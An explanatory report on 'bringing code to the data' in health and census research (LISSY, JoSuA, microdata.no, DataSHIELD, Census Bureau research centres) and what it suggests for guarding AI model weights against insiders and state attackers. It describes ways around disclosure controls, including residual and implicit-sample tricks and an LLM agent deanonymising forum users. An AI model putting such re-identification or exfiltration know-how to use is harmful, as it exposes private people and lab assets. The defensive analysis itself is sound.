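# Running researchers' code on protected data: what health and census research can teach AI labs about protecting model weights

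## What does it mean to bring code to the data, and why might AI labs copy it?

Bringing code to the data is a way of doing research on confidential records. The organisation that holds the records keeps them on its own computers. Researchers send in a program, or log in and work there, and take away only their results. Several national statistical offices have worked like this since the early 2000s, and health services have begun to do the same with medical records. AI developers have a comparable problem, because their researchers work every day with model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody should be able to take those away. Statistical offices have long experience of letting researchers use files without giving them copies.

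These records are microdata, which the OECD's *Expert Group for International Collaboration on Microdata Access Final Report* (2014) defines as files in which each record represents one unit (a person, a household or a business). A published table might show how many people in a town have diabetes, while the microdata behind it have a row for every resident. Researchers want the rows because a table covers only the questions its compilers thought of. To find out whether a drug raises the risk of stroke in older patients with kidney disease, for example, they need individual histories.

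### Three ways to give researchers confidential records

The oldest method is to send researchers a copy of the data. The researcher signs a licence, receives the file and can see everything in it. The holder then has no technical control over the data, so agencies tend to remove some information before sending it. The OECD glossary separates public use files, which statisticians have altered until they no longer count as confidential, from scientific use files, which remain confidential and go only to researchers who accept conditions. Once the file is sent, the holder relies on the contract and has little means of knowing whether people keep to it. The British government commissioned the Goldacre Review's *Better, Broader, Safer*, a 2022 study of health data. People repeatedly told the review team that analysts with a downloaded copy of National Health Service (NHS) records commonly ran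 a "quick" analysis that their permissions did not cover. The reviewers thought this was probably the most common form of misuse, and probably less dangerous than many others.

With remote access, the file stays at the statistical office and researchers work on it from elsewhere over an encrypted connection. The method grew out of research data centres, which are supervised rooms inside statistical offices where the computers ideally have no internet connection, no email and no working port for a memory stick. According to *Remote access issues*, a chapter of a handbook for statistical offices, researchers found travelling to these rooms a serious problem even in a country as small as the Netherlands. With remote access, the office's server does the computing and sends only pictures of the screen, so researchers can read individual records and run any analysis on them but cannot save the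 file to their own computers. To take away a table or graph, they must ask for its release, and staff check it first. Only approved output can therefore leave, along with whatever someone remembers or copies down from the screen.

Under remote execution, the researcher does not see the records. The data holder supplies a full description of the variables, and the researcher writes a script and sends it in. Staff read the script for commands that would print individual cases, run it, check the output and send that back. Some forbidden commands look harmless, such as one that lists the residuals from a regression. Each residual is the difference between a person's real value and the value the model predicts, so anyone who has the model can add the residual to the prediction and recover the real value.

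Bringing code to the data slows research. A researcher who cannot see the data cannot see why a script failed, and each misplaced bracket may mean another wait for the office to reply. Data holders reduce these delays by handing out dummy data, an artificial file with the structure of the real one but invented contents, on which researchers can debug their scripts without waiting. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing English family doctors' records, has its users develop all their code this way. Dummy data do not reduce the work of the staff who do the checking, however. Statisticians often try several models before they settle on one, and the office has to check them all because it cannot tell in advance which will succeed. The International Household Survey Network's *Alternatives to microdata sharing* describes both remote execution and remote access as typically costly and technically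 demanding.

In Britain, a facility of either kind is usually called a trusted research environment, or TRE. It is a secure system in which approved researchers analyse confidential data and from which only checked results may leave. People use the label loosely, and the Goldacre Review found some who applied it to little more than a shared folder with a list of permitted users.

### Why removing the names is not enough

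Agencies need these systems because deleting the names from a file doesn't make it safe to publish. Many have tried pseudonymisation, in which a computer replaces each patient's name, address and patient number with a code. The same patient always gets the same code, which makes the file useful because researchers can follow one person over the years. But it also means that anyone who recognises a single event in a record can read the rest of it.

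Recognising a person in a dataset takes surprisingly little information. In August 2016 the Australian health department published the medical and pharmaceutical bills of about 2.9 million people, a tenth of the population, covering 1984 to 2014. It had encrypted the patients' identity numbers and shifted every date at random by up to two weeks. In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) tried matching the file against public online information about well-known Australians. One Australian Rules football captain's reported injuries and operations, year of birth and moves between states fitted exactly one record. That record also held up to thirty years of other bills that the newspapers had not reported.

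A unique match in a one-in-ten sample does not prove identity, because somebody outside the sample might fit the same facts. Culnane and colleagues ran 43 searches on such a sample and found seven unique matches, a rate they considered consistent with a tenth of their targets being in the file, allowing for chance and perhaps a mistake or two. That doubt doesn't arise in a database that covers a whole population, such as those held by national health services. The target doesn't have to be famous either. The Goldacre Review points out that a woman's approximate age, her area and the rough dates of her children's births can be enough to identify her, and other parents at her children's school know all of those.

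Blurring the data further offers limited protection. With dates shifted by up to two weeks, more than 55,000 mothers in the Australian file were unique in the timing of their children's births. Culnane and colleagues calculated that shifts of up to 90 days would still leave more than 9,000 unique, and errors that large would spoil many studies of pregnancy.

Matching scattered facts to a person used to take an investigator's time, which protected most people most of the time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI has removed that protection. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their accounts to a LinkedIn profile, summarised their posts, deleted direct identifiers and gave the summaries to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, for one to four dollars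 a profile. The test used forum posts rather than medical bills, and as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who make their identity public are easier to find than most. But the agent found people the same way the footballer was identified, by matching small facts to a name.

Pseudonymisation still stops an analyst from accidentally seeing a colleague's name while compiling a table about early pregnancy, but the Goldacre Review regards such accidental discovery as the only threat that pseudonymisation meaningfully addresses by itself. The Goldacre Review advises treating detailed national health data as though the names and addresses were still attached, and no longer distributing copies.

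### The AI lab's version of the problem

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. To run the model, a computer needs both the weights and the architecture, which specifies how those numbers combine. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point in training, and a long training run produces many.

Several kinds of researcher need a model's weights. People who train models restart runs from a checkpoint and compare one checkpoint with another. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a model arrives at its answers, read the values inside it and change them to see what happens. Safety testers may train a model a little further (fine-tuning) to find out what a less careful user could get it to do. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, distinguish four styles of access: sampling a model's outputs,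 inspecting it, fine-tuning it and modifying it. They argue that safety researchers need considerably more than sampling, which is all an ordinary chat window offers, to work effectively.

The simplest way to provide this access is to let researchers copy the model's weights, much as a statistical office once posted out data files. The weights are worth stealing because they spare the thief the cost of training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, against an estimated half a cent or less to have a model process a thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. Whoever holds the weights can also run the model with no monitoring or restrictions. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day, citing a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French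 company Mistral in 2024. Kembery and colleagues make the same point about deliberate release, noting that once people can download a model, it can spread across the world permanently.

RAND proposed five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to describe how well a developer guards its weights, each defined by the attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 stops amateurs. SL2 stops most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target and make only a moderate effort. SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees. SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies. SL5 would stop most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities, but RAND judged in 2024 that it was not yet achievable.

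Researchers' access matters from SL3 upwards because the attackers include employees with legitimate logins and outsiders who have stolen those logins. The specialists RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about what to do. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls drastically, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND suggests that narrower interfaces would ease much of this disagreement, since most uses of a model do not require reading its weights in full. If that is also true of research, a lab could let many people work on a checkpoint while allowing very few to copy it.

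### Structured access and the comparison with health data

Work on AI policy has already suggested borrowing from health research. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* uses the term "structured access" for arrangements that let people use and study an AI system within limits designed to prevent leaks and misuse. Its main example is GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Researchers could send it text over the internet and study the replies, while the weights stayed on OpenAI's machines and the company could cut off anyone who broke its rules. Shevlane favors this approach because it is reversible. People often discover what a technology does only when it is too late to withdraw it, but a developer that still holds the only copy can withdraw access.

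Sending text to a finished model and reading its replies gives an interpretability researcher very little, though. Shevlane therefore asks whether outsiders could study a model's internal workings without receiving its parameters. He suggests that researchers submit code and get results back, as some holders of health data already arrange. He also proposes offering them checkpoints from earlier in training, so they can trace how a model's abilities and behaviour developed.

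Shevlane was thinking of academics outside the company, but the same design could apply to a lab's own staff. Kembery and colleagues note that research on model access has tended to neglect this group. A researcher would write an experiment and debug it on a small stand-in model, the equivalent of dummy data. The lab, in the role of the statistical office, would then run the experiment inside a closed system on the real checkpoint, the equivalent of the patient file. The researcher would receive measurements and graphs after a check.

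How much of the health and census experience applies to model weights depends on the secret and the attacker. A medical database contains millions of separate secrets, and a single figure can reveal one of them, such as a table cell that describes only one patient. The weights are closer to one very large secret. A thief needs nearly the whole set, which for a leading model runs to terabytes, while a typical research result is a table or a graph. In this respect the lab's task looks easier, but the attacker makes it harder. The cases of misuse that the Goldacre Review describes in health care involve people who already had access: analysts who ran a study outside their permissions, and staff who looked up former partners, colleagues or celebrities. A lab that aims for SL5 has to expect attacks from a foreign intelligence service.

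## How do remote job submission systems for survey and administrative data work?

The Luxembourg Income Study (LIS) collects household surveys from many countries and recodes them so that researchers can compare incomes across borders. Coder (2000) explains in *User Services and Data Management in the Luxembourg Income Study* that member countries supplied much of the data on condition that nobody redistribute or copy them. LIS therefore kept the files on its own computers and had researchers send in their programs by email. By 2000 this system, called LISSY, was the only way to use the data, and it still runs.

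LISSY still accepts jobs by email. The message must be plain text, with the program in the body and not in an attachment. According to LIS's *How to*, the first four lines state the researcher's user name, the password, the statistical package and the database. If any of these is wrong, LISSY runs nothing and replies with an error message. Otherwise it runs the program and sends the output to the researcher's registered address, even if the job came from a different one. The results of a job emailed with a stolen password therefore go to the password's owner. The web page that LIS now recommends gives less protection against stolen passwords, because anyone who logs in with the password can read the results of recent jobs there.

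### One job through LISSY

Suppose a researcher wants to know how unequal household incomes were in Luxembourg in 2010. She registers with LIS, which grants access for a year at a time, and downloads a small file of dummy data to test her program on. She can write the program in R, SAS, SPSS or Stata, all common statistical packages.

To run the program on the real survey, she changes little more than the file name. LIS's *Job Submission* explains that every file has a short alias that combines a country code, a year and a letter for the file type. The household file for Luxembourg in 2010 is lu10h, and the person file is lu10p. A Stata user writes "use $lu10h" and LISSY supplies the data.

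LISSY checks the program before running it and the output afterwards. LIS tells users to leave out commands that display records, such as "print" in SAS and SPSS or "list" in Stata. It also bars Stata commands that delete files, move between folders or list a folder's contents, which act on the server rather than the survey data. Frequency tables of continuous variables are barred too, because a table of exact incomes would have a row for almost every household and would effectively print that column of the data.

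When LISSY detects something suspicious, it moves the job to a secure area and notifies the researcher that it is "set for review". A staff member then has to read it, which can take some time. LISSY also holds back very long output, so LIS advises researchers to split large programs into several short ones. Researchers who want to combine the survey with their own file must first email the file to LIS for approval. LIS promises results for most ordinary jobs within a couple of minutes. Results arrive as plain text, though the web page can also supply graphs as image files.

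A list of forbidden commands stops only the tricks known to the people who wrote it. LIS therefore also forbids viewing individual records by any means, and it can end the access of anyone who tries. With graphs, it is hard to say what counts as viewing a record. LIS's own example of a graph in R plots years of schooling against wages, with one dot for each person in the Luxembourg file. But Simard's *Real Time Remote Access at Statistics Canada* reproduces a classification by European statisticians that counts pictures of the actual data as unsafe. Reading a dot off an image gives only an approximate wage, but that might be enough to identify the highest earner in a small country.

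### JoSuA: drafts to look at, publications to download

Germany's Institute for Employment Research (IAB) holds social security records that track people's jobs and spells of unemployment day by day, some from as far back as 1975. It could not always let researchers view these records remotely. *Data Documentation and Remote Computing at the International Data Service Center* (Askitas 2008) explains that, in Germany, showing data on a screen counted as transferring the data to wherever the screen was. If the law forbade that transfer, remote viewing was also illegal. Researchers could instead travel to a secure workplace or email a script to the IAB's research data centre (FDZ, from its German initials).

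Staff at the centre copied each emailed script by hand onto an isolated network, ran it, and fetched the output for review. *A Modern Job Submission Application* (Eberle, Müller and Heining, 2016) reports that this became harder to manage as the number of jobs rose, reaching about 1,800 in 2014. In April 2015 the centre switched to JoSuA (Job Submission Application), which copies and runs the scripts automatically. Another German institute, the Institute for the Study of Labor, had developed it. Askitas describes a design in which the protected side pulls in waiting jobs and nobody can make it send the original data out.

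A researcher prepares Stata scripts on artificial data, uploads them to a website and chooses a mode. In the mode for publications and presentations, a member of the scientific staff reads the output and then releases it as a downloadable text file. In the mode for internal use, a program checks the output instead of a person. It removes forbidden patterns and converts the remaining text into pictures, which the researcher can view on the website but cannot download. The pictures become inaccessible as soon as the project submits its next publication job.

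This arrangement saves work because researchers publish very little of what they compute. They use most runs only to check whether a variable came out right or which of several models fits best. By 2016 researchers were submitting about 700 jobs a month, more than four times as many as in 2014, and they chose the internal mode for 85% of them. A manual check took 16 minutes on average in 2015, although some took three hours. At that average, checking all 700 jobs would have taken staff about 187 hours a month. Staff spent about 90 hours on checks in the whole first quarter of 2016, down from 120 in the first quarter of 2015, before JoSuA.

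The drawback is that researchers now see results that only a program has checked. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that automatic filters never catch everything, and nothing technical prevents a user from photographing the screen. The centre relies on a contract with the researcher's institution that forbids screenshots and photographs, and it displays a watermark behind the results as a reminder. The contract also forbids researchers from emailing internal results, even to the centre's own staff. FDZ's *How to use JoSuA* instructs users who have a question about a result to send the project and job numbers instead.

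JoSuA also limits each project to nine internal jobs a day and eight publication jobs a month. According to FDZ's *JoSuA manual*, the results of any one job may not exceed 20 files or 8 megabytes. A project can therefore download at most 64 megabytes of results a month, however much it computes. Researchers may add their own Stata commands, but only as plain text and after a review. The centre does not accept compiled add-ons, which a reviewer could not read.

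### Statistics Canada: tables without a human checker

Statistics Canada removed the human checker from routine jobs by limiting the statistics researchers can calculate. Its Real Time Remote Access system began in 2010 as a pilot for a few federal departments. Users submit SAS programs and get tables back without seeing the records. Statistics Canada's *Real Time Remote Access* lists the permitted statistics: frequencies, means, percentiles, percentage distributions, proportions, ratios and shares. Programs must calculate these with the agency's ready-made procedures, which lets Statistics Canada apply its confidentiality rules automatically.

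Around those procedures, users can write their own SAS code to select people or define new variables, as long as they avoid several dozen keywords. Statistics Canada's *System limitations* lists these keywords, which include commands that write files, send them over a network or pick out the first or last record. SAS also normally logs how many records each step handled, so a user could narrow a selection until the log showed the exact size of a tiny group. To prevent this, the system replaces all these counts with a row of x's.

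The tables also contain no exact counts, because the software rounds each figure to a multiple of a base number, which differs from survey to survey. It then adjusts the rounded figures so that rows and columns add up as closely as possible. According to Simard, this adjustment made it difficult to produce tables in "real time". A table of three variables with three categories each has 48 sums to reconcile, while a table of five variables can have nearly 4,000. In one test, a million rounds of adjustment took about three hours. Users of the pilot waited half an hour on average. The team shortened the wait by allowing fewer rounds for big tables, so the figures in those tables add up less closely.

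Simard rated the disclosure risk of this system as higher than that of the agency's research data centres, even though researchers in the centres can see the records. Staff check what leaves a centre, whereas this system's automatic checks may miss something, and a user may learn confidential information by combining many tables that each passed. The agency allows each user ten successful programs a day, with at most ten tables each. This slows down anyone who is combining tables, but a patient user could still collect thousands in a few months. Statistics Canada also reviews submitted programs from time to time to check that they relate to the approved project.

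### microdata.no: a language with the protection built in

Norway's microdata.no gives users far more freedom without showing them any records. Statistics Norway runs it with Sikt, the national agency for shared services in education and research. Users write commands in a language made for the service to link registers, select groups, create variables and run tables or regressions. Once an institution has signed a contract, its researchers can analyse any variable without applying for each project.

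Researchers doubted at first that they could work without seeing individual records. *Instant Access to Microdata* (Heldal, Johansen and Risnes) reports that these doubts gave way to optimism around the launch of microdata.no in March 2018, mainly because access was instant, cheap and required no formal application. In February 2024 the service had about 1,500 registered users, with up to 200 active in a month, according to *microdata.no* (Gløersen, 2024). A later paper, *Microdata.no* (Schnelle, Gløersen and Sjøberg), reports close to 80 institutions, more than 700 variables and about 500 publications that cite the service.

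The service protects people by adding small errors to its results. In the original design, a user could not analyse a population of fewer than 1,000 people, and the system shifted every count by up to five. A shift of that size could turn a count of 12 into 8 but would make little difference to a count of 12,000. The same request always receives the same shift. Otherwise, a user could repeat the request and average out the errors.

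One billionaire can dominate the average income of a small town, so the system limits extreme values through winsorization. It replaces every income above the 99th percentile with the income at that percentile, does the equivalent at the bottom, and repeats the step for each subgroup the user selects. Differential privacy requires adding noise to set a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the published results. Heldal and colleagues decided against this noise because they judged that it would damage the results too much.

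Schnelle and colleagues write that users cannot manipulate the tool to reveal confidential information. Klungre (2025), also of Statistics Norway, warns in *Output SDC Measures and User Behaviour Detection in microdata.no* that someone could still infer confidential facts by combining the answers to a sequence of queries. Klungre's view is more convincing, because a constant shift defeats a user who repeats the same question but not one who asks many slightly different ones. Statistics Norway does not rely on the noise alone. The service also logs everything users do, and software searches their scripts for patterns that suggest misuse.

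### DataSHIELD: approved functions only

Medical researchers often need patient records from several hospitals or countries whose data holders will not pool them. DataSHIELD, an open-source project that began in 2009, lets researchers analyse the records where they are. *DataSHIELD*, a paper on the platform's disclosure risks, explains that each dataset stays behind its holder's firewall and the researcher's software sends the same commands to every site. Each site does its own calculation and returns a summary.

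DataSHIELD's commands look like ordinary R, but a filter on each server lets only DataSHIELD's functions and the code they depend on run, according to *Federated generalized additive models for location, scale and shape*. *‘dstidyverse’* presents an extension for rearranging data that permits about three dozen named operations, such as rounding and taking a square root, and blocks everything else. This is stricter than LISSY's approach, which blocks a list of known dangers and so may let an unfamiliar command through.

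The approved functions also withhold some of their results. A user can fit a linear model but cannot see the residuals, and a summary must cover a minimum number of people. *dsSynthetic* presents a tool that generates dummy data for debugging.

Functions that were each approved separately can still reveal protected data when combined. *Accessibility of covariance information creates vulnerability in Federated Learning frameworks* demonstrates an attack that recovers individual values by combining means with covariances, which measure how two variables move together. DataSHIELD supplies both and sets low minimum sample sizes, requiring more than three people for a mean and more than six for a covariance. The data holder does not review commands before they run, so nobody would notice the attack in time to stop it.

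DataSHIELD's developers did not design it to withstand a determined attacker who already has an account. *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* says the platform assumes "honest-but-curious" users, who follow the procedure but may try to learn what they can from the answers. The platform offers no formal worst-case guarantee. Its authors know of no real attack of this kind, and because the servers log every session, a data holder could trace a breach to the user and withdraw access. That is a reasonable deterrent for an academic whose career depends on the data, but it would do little against someone who wanted the records only once and did not mind being caught.

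### Free code or automatic results

These systems differ mainly in how much freedom they give the programmer and how much work they leave for a human checker.

| System | Code that researchers may write | Who checks the results | When results arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISSY | R, SAS, SPSS or Stata, without certain commands | Software, with staff reviewing suspicious jobs | Usually within minutes |
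| JoSuA, internal use | Stata scripts | Software | Usually within minutes, to view only |
| JoSuA, publication | Stata scripts | Staff | After a manual review |
| Real Time Remote Access | SAS that calls the agency's table procedures | Software | After half an hour on average in the pilot |
| microdata.no | The service's own command language | Software | During the session |
| DataSHIELD | Approved functions | Software at each site | During the session |

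When an agency accepts ordinary code, researchers can use methods it has never seen before, and somebody then has to judge the results. The handbook chapter *Remote access issues* points out that staff can look at the data behind a risky result and release part of that result, where an automatic system would block the whole command. Reviewing results this way takes staff time.

Automatic checking requires the agency to make those judgements in advance. Simard explains that Statistics Canada would need a separate method for every combination of statistic and software, such as medians in SAS or proportions in SPSS. Even a rule as simple as requiring each figure to be based on at least ten people can be hard to program. The team also considered distorting the records once, at the start, and then letting researchers run a wide range of analyses on them. This would have saved a lot of programming,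 but every study would have used distorted data. In 2011 the agency hoped to offer statistical modelling within three to five years, but the list of permitted statistics on its website still does not include regressions.

An agency can combine approaches within a single study. JoSuA has software check drafts and staff check publications. OpenSAFELY, the platform for English doctors' records, has researchers select patients in a restricted query language, ehrQL, and then analyse their records in ordinary code. An AI lab could also combine approaches. Approved functions would suit measurements that researchers repeat on many checkpoints, because the lab would have to examine each function only once. They would suit interpretability research less well, because much of that work consists of inventing new measurements, and each would need approval before researchers knew whether it was useful.

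## How do census research data centres control researchers who can see the records?

Unlike LISSY and microdata.no, which hide records from researchers, the US Census Bureau lets approved researchers see the records and protects them by controlling the researchers and the place where they work. That place is a Federal Statistical Research Data Center (FSRDC), a secure laboratory that the Bureau runs with a university or other research institution. Researchers there can open any record in the files their project covers. They swear to keep what they see secret for life, and Bureau staff check every result they want to take out. The Bureau operates 37 of these centres, according to its page *Federal Statistical Research Data Centers*, last revised in February 2026.

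### Approval and the oath

A researcher starts by contacting the administrator of a nearby centre, then submits a proposal through a website that 16 federal statistical agencies share. The project must have a statistical purpose, meaning that it describes groups and is not used in decisions about a particular person or business.

A project that uses the Census Bureau's own data must also benefit the Bureau. This requirement comes from Title 13 of the US Code, which governs the census. Under Title 13, only sworn officers and employees may examine individual records, as the Bureau notes in a paper on its disclosure rules. The Bureau can swear in outsiders, but only to assist with its own work. Michigan RDC's *Benefits to the U.S. Census Bureau* therefore asks applicants to explain in writing how their research will help the Bureau's data collection. An economist studying factory closures might,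 for example, offer to report on gaps in the business survey she uses. The Bureau will not release a project's final results until the researcher has submitted an account of the benefits, according to *The Researcher Handbook* (2026).

The proposal also fixes which files the researcher will see. One application that the SAP Portal received in April 2026 is for 60 months of access at three centres and lists the files needed, including the ten-yearly census and the American Community Survey. A researcher who later wants another dataset, or wants to pursue an idea the proposal does not cover, must ask again. The Bureau rarely expands a project, never does so more than twice, and refuses to release results outside the approved topic.

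Applicants then undergo a background investigation and give their fingerprints, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data*. They must also have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years. Those who pass receive Special Sworn Status and face the same penalties as the Bureau's own employees, which are a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. They renew the status every year and repeat their security training. Their duty of secrecy continues after the status ends.

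Under that duty, revealing that a particular company is in the data counts as a disclosure, just as revealing names or incomes does. It is also illegal for researchers to browse records out of curiosity, even if they never tell anyone what they found.

### Inside the centre

The census and tax records are stored on servers in Bowie, Maryland, not at the centres. Researchers reach them through thin clients, which are computers without hard drives, so a stolen one would hold no data. According to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*, a thin client can only display what the server sends and pass back keystrokes and mouse movements.

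Each project has its own space on the server, and only Bureau staff can move files between spaces, even when the same researcher works in both. Staff also upload any outside data that a researcher wants to add. Researchers can use ordinary software such as R, Stata and Python, without the lists of forbidden commands that LISSY and Statistics Canada impose.

The laboratory has no internet connection, and researchers may not bring in laptops or memory sticks. Badge readers record who enters, security cameras watch the room, and Bureau staff monitor what users do on the server. Researchers must not open the door to cleaners or to a colleague who has forgotten a badge.

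None of these controls prevents a researcher from remembering a number, so the Bureau also regulates notes and conversation. Handwritten notes must stay in the laboratory. Two co-authors who both have Special Sworn Status may not discuss unreleased results over lunch, and neither may type a remembered figure into an email, even one addressed to the Bureau. These rules depend on the researcher's honesty. They matter a great deal for microdata because one remembered figure can reveal a company's sales. They would matter less to an AI lab, since nobody can memorise terabytes of model weights or copy them from a screen by hand, and the lab would face a greater risk from the files that leave the system.

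Some researchers can also work from home, under conditions set out in the Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research*, last revised in April 2025. New researchers must start in a centre. They can later connect from one approved room in their home if every dataset in their project is eligible. Most of the Bureau's own data qualify, including those that contain tax records, but six partner agencies, including the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics, do not allow home access to theirs. An administrator inspects the room by video at least once a year, and a researcher who moves house loses access until the Bureau approves the new room.

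The rules on phones are stricter for researchers working at home. In a centre, researchers may keep a phone with them as long as they do not make calls or go online. In a home office, they may not have a phone, tablet or second computer. This is sensible because no administrator is there to notice someone photographing the screen.

### How results leave

To get a table released, a researcher copies it into a special folder on the server and requests a review. FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) requires the researcher to include a memo on the results and the samples behind them, counts showing that those samples are large enough, and the programs that produced everything. The researcher checks the request first. The centre's administrator then checks it and passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer, who can approve most requests alone. Unusual or very large requests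 go to the Disclosure Review Board, which sets the rules. The Bureau emails the approved files to the researcher.

Much of the review concerns samples. Every average or regression coefficient describes a set of people or firms, and that set must be big enough to hide each member. But two big samples can differ by only a few members, and the Census Bureau calls the group that makes up the difference an implicit sample. In an example from the Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023), one analysis covers 1,270 observations and another covers 750 of the same ones, which leaves an implicit sample of 520. That is probably big enough to hide each member, but an implicit sample of two would be too small.

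Suppose a researcher releases the average income of 1,000 people, which is $50,000. She then drops two of them as unusual and releases the average for the other 998, which is $49,100. The first group's incomes total $50,000,000 and the second group's total $49,001,800, so the two people she dropped earned $998,200 between them. Either one could subtract their own income to find the other's. Rounding both averages to four significant digits, the precision the Bureau allows for regression coefficients, would change the $998,200 figure by at most about $10,000. The Bureau also rounds the published sample sizes, which makes the subtraction harder, but it does not rely on rounding alone.

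A reviewer who saw only the second average would approve it, because a sample of 998 is large enough. Researchers must therefore declare every sample and subsample behind their results and explain how each relates to earlier releases. Whenever they want the same estimates for a sample and for part of it, they must also supply counts for the rest of the sample.

Implicit samples can arise by accident. Statistical software often drops records with missing values, so two regressions that seem to use the same people may differ by a few people. Researchers therefore have to count the records each model used. The Bureau also advises them to settle on their samples before publishing anything, because a small change afterwards can make the new results impossible to release.

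Even well-separated samples become risky when researchers release many results about them, since someone might combine those results to reconstruct the underlying records. The Bureau therefore counts estimates. A coefficient and its standard error count as one, while a smoothed histogram drawn through 40 points counts as 40. If a researcher corrects a mistake and releases the figure again, it counts twice. The board must review a request once the total from the same or closely related samples passes 5,000 estimates, or once the main sample has fewer than 30 people or firms for each estimate. A study of 12,000 firms reaches the second limit at 400 estimates, the equivalent of ten such histograms. The 5,000 limit comes first only for samples of more than 150,000. The count runs across requests, so splitting the results among several does not avoid a review.

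Researchers are also supposed to consider results from other projects and official publications, but the Census Bureau concedes that knowing every earlier release from a sample can be difficult or even impossible. It expects them at least to keep track of their own work. Two teams could therefore publish averages for almost the same group of firms without either team, or its reviewer, noticing the overlap. Reviewers also depend on what researchers tell them. They receive the programs and can check the counts, but a researcher who deliberately disguised a sample would be harder to catch than one who forgot to mention it. The threat of prison gives researchers a strong reason to be honest, though it may do little to deter a thief working for a foreign state.

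### Drafts stay inside

JoSuA uses software to check the many drafts that researchers never publish. At a census centre these drafts need no check, because researchers view them inside the centre. Members of a project can discuss them through a chat program on the server.

The Bureau strongly discourages requests to release these intermediate results. Each one takes reviewers' time, adds to the count of estimates and may create an implicit sample that blocks a later, more important table. For a conference talk, researchers can instead release only the sign of each result (positive or negative) and whether it is statistically significant. A table might then show that older firms have higher sales, but not by how much. In 2024 the centres told researchers to allow at least a week for this kind of release and at least eight weeks for numbers. Signs alone normally do not count towards the 5,000,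 and researchers can still change the sample afterwards.

Programs also need a review before they leave, usually a short one, because researchers can write information about the data into them. A comment such as "Only a few observations were dropped here" reveals something about the data, and so does a median income typed into the code as a cut-off. Reviewers have seen a sharp rise in the number and size of requests to release programs, because more journals now ask authors to submit their code. An AI lab that reviewed only its researchers' tables and graphs would miss information that leaves in their code.

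### What researchers gain from seeing the records

Exploratory work is much easier when researchers can see the data. DataSHIELD hides a regression's residuals, but a researcher at a census centre can plot them, find the firm that fits worst and open its record to see why. She cannot take the plot out of the centre, because it shows individual firms, but she can use what she learned to choose a better model.

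Cleaning data also tends to require looking at them. If a firm's payroll rises a thousandfold in one year and falls back the next, somebody probably reported it in dollars instead of thousands of dollars. A researcher who can see the firm's other answers can quickly check this, while one working by remote execution has to anticipate the error and write a test for it. The Bureau encourages researchers to put their cleaning and linking programs in a shared library on the server so that other projects do not have to repeat the work.

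Seeing the records also helps researchers link datasets, for similar reasons. Researchers may bring in outside data, such as a purchased list of companies, and match it to the Bureau's records. The Census Bureau's *Select Projects* highlights studies that combined census files with external sources in new ways. Remote systems can link files too, as microdata.no does with Norwegian registers, but those registers are designed to fit together. Matching untidy company names takes judgement, and it helps if researchers can see which matches failed.

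### Delays and closures in 2025 and 2026

The main drawback of this access for researchers is the time it takes to get approval. NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives figures for all the agencies that share the application website, including those that provide data in other ways. In 2025 the agencies took an average of 53 days to review an application that involved one agency and 129 days to review one that involved several. Applications that also need approval from outside the system, such as from a state government, have averaged 196 days since the website opened in December 2022.

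After that, the researcher must obtain Special Sworn Status, travel to a centre and, in many cases, pay for a seat. Once the work is done, the Census Bureau advises allowing at least six weeks for the release of results, and correcting a mistake found after release can take another six weeks. LISSY, by comparison, usually returns a table within minutes.

Staff cuts have made access less dependable. In 2025, four agencies paused reviews, postponed applications or withdrew datasets because they lacked staff or money. The most severe case was the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which provides some of its data through the centres. In July 2025 it suspended access to all but six of its restricted datasets and cancelled nearly all the projects using the others, including some already under way. Shevlane valued structured access because the holder can withdraw it, but here withdrawal meant that researchers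 lost their data partway through a study and had no copy.

NCSES counted 317 applications in 2025, down from an average of about 437 a year over the previous two years, and attributes part of the fall to these pauses. For the centres themselves, a Census Bureau notice last revised in April 2025 mentions more than 600 current and completed projects using the bureau's data, though that count may be older than the revision.

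The Census Bureau has also shrunk, from 13,232 employees in the 2024 financial year to 10,683 in July 2026, although it had begun hiring again (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, *2026 Midyear Update*, 2026). These totals include part-time interviewers and do not show how many reviewers the centres lost. Reviews do not appear to have slowed, since the Bureau advised researchers to allow eight weeks for numerical results in 2024 and six in 2026. Both figures are planning guidance rather than measured averages.

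A change in disclosure policy has left the centres largely unaffected. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) restricted the methods, including adding random noise, that the Census Bureau may use to protect its official statistics. The order does not apply to research done in the centres, according to the Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026). Reviewers can therefore still require noise in results about small areas, where the Bureau often considers it necessary.

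## What are the Five Safes, and how do UK trusted research environments apply them?

British agencies, like the US Census Bureau, combine several kinds of control, which they describe using a framework called the Five Safes. According to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, the framework began as a description of the Virtual Microdata Laboratory, a secure research facility at the Office for National Statistics (ONS). The first version, from 2003, had four parts. Agencies in Australia and New Zealand later adopted the framework, and South Australia wrote it into a data-sharing law in 2016.

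The framework asks five questions of anyone who plans to give researchers access to confidential data:

- Safe projects: is this a lawful and worthwhile use of the data?
- Safe people: are the researchers trustworthy, and do they know how to protect the data?
- Safe settings: which technical controls prevent people from misusing the data or taking them away?
- Safe data: how easily could someone recognise a person in the records?
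- Safe outputs: could the results still reveal something about a person?

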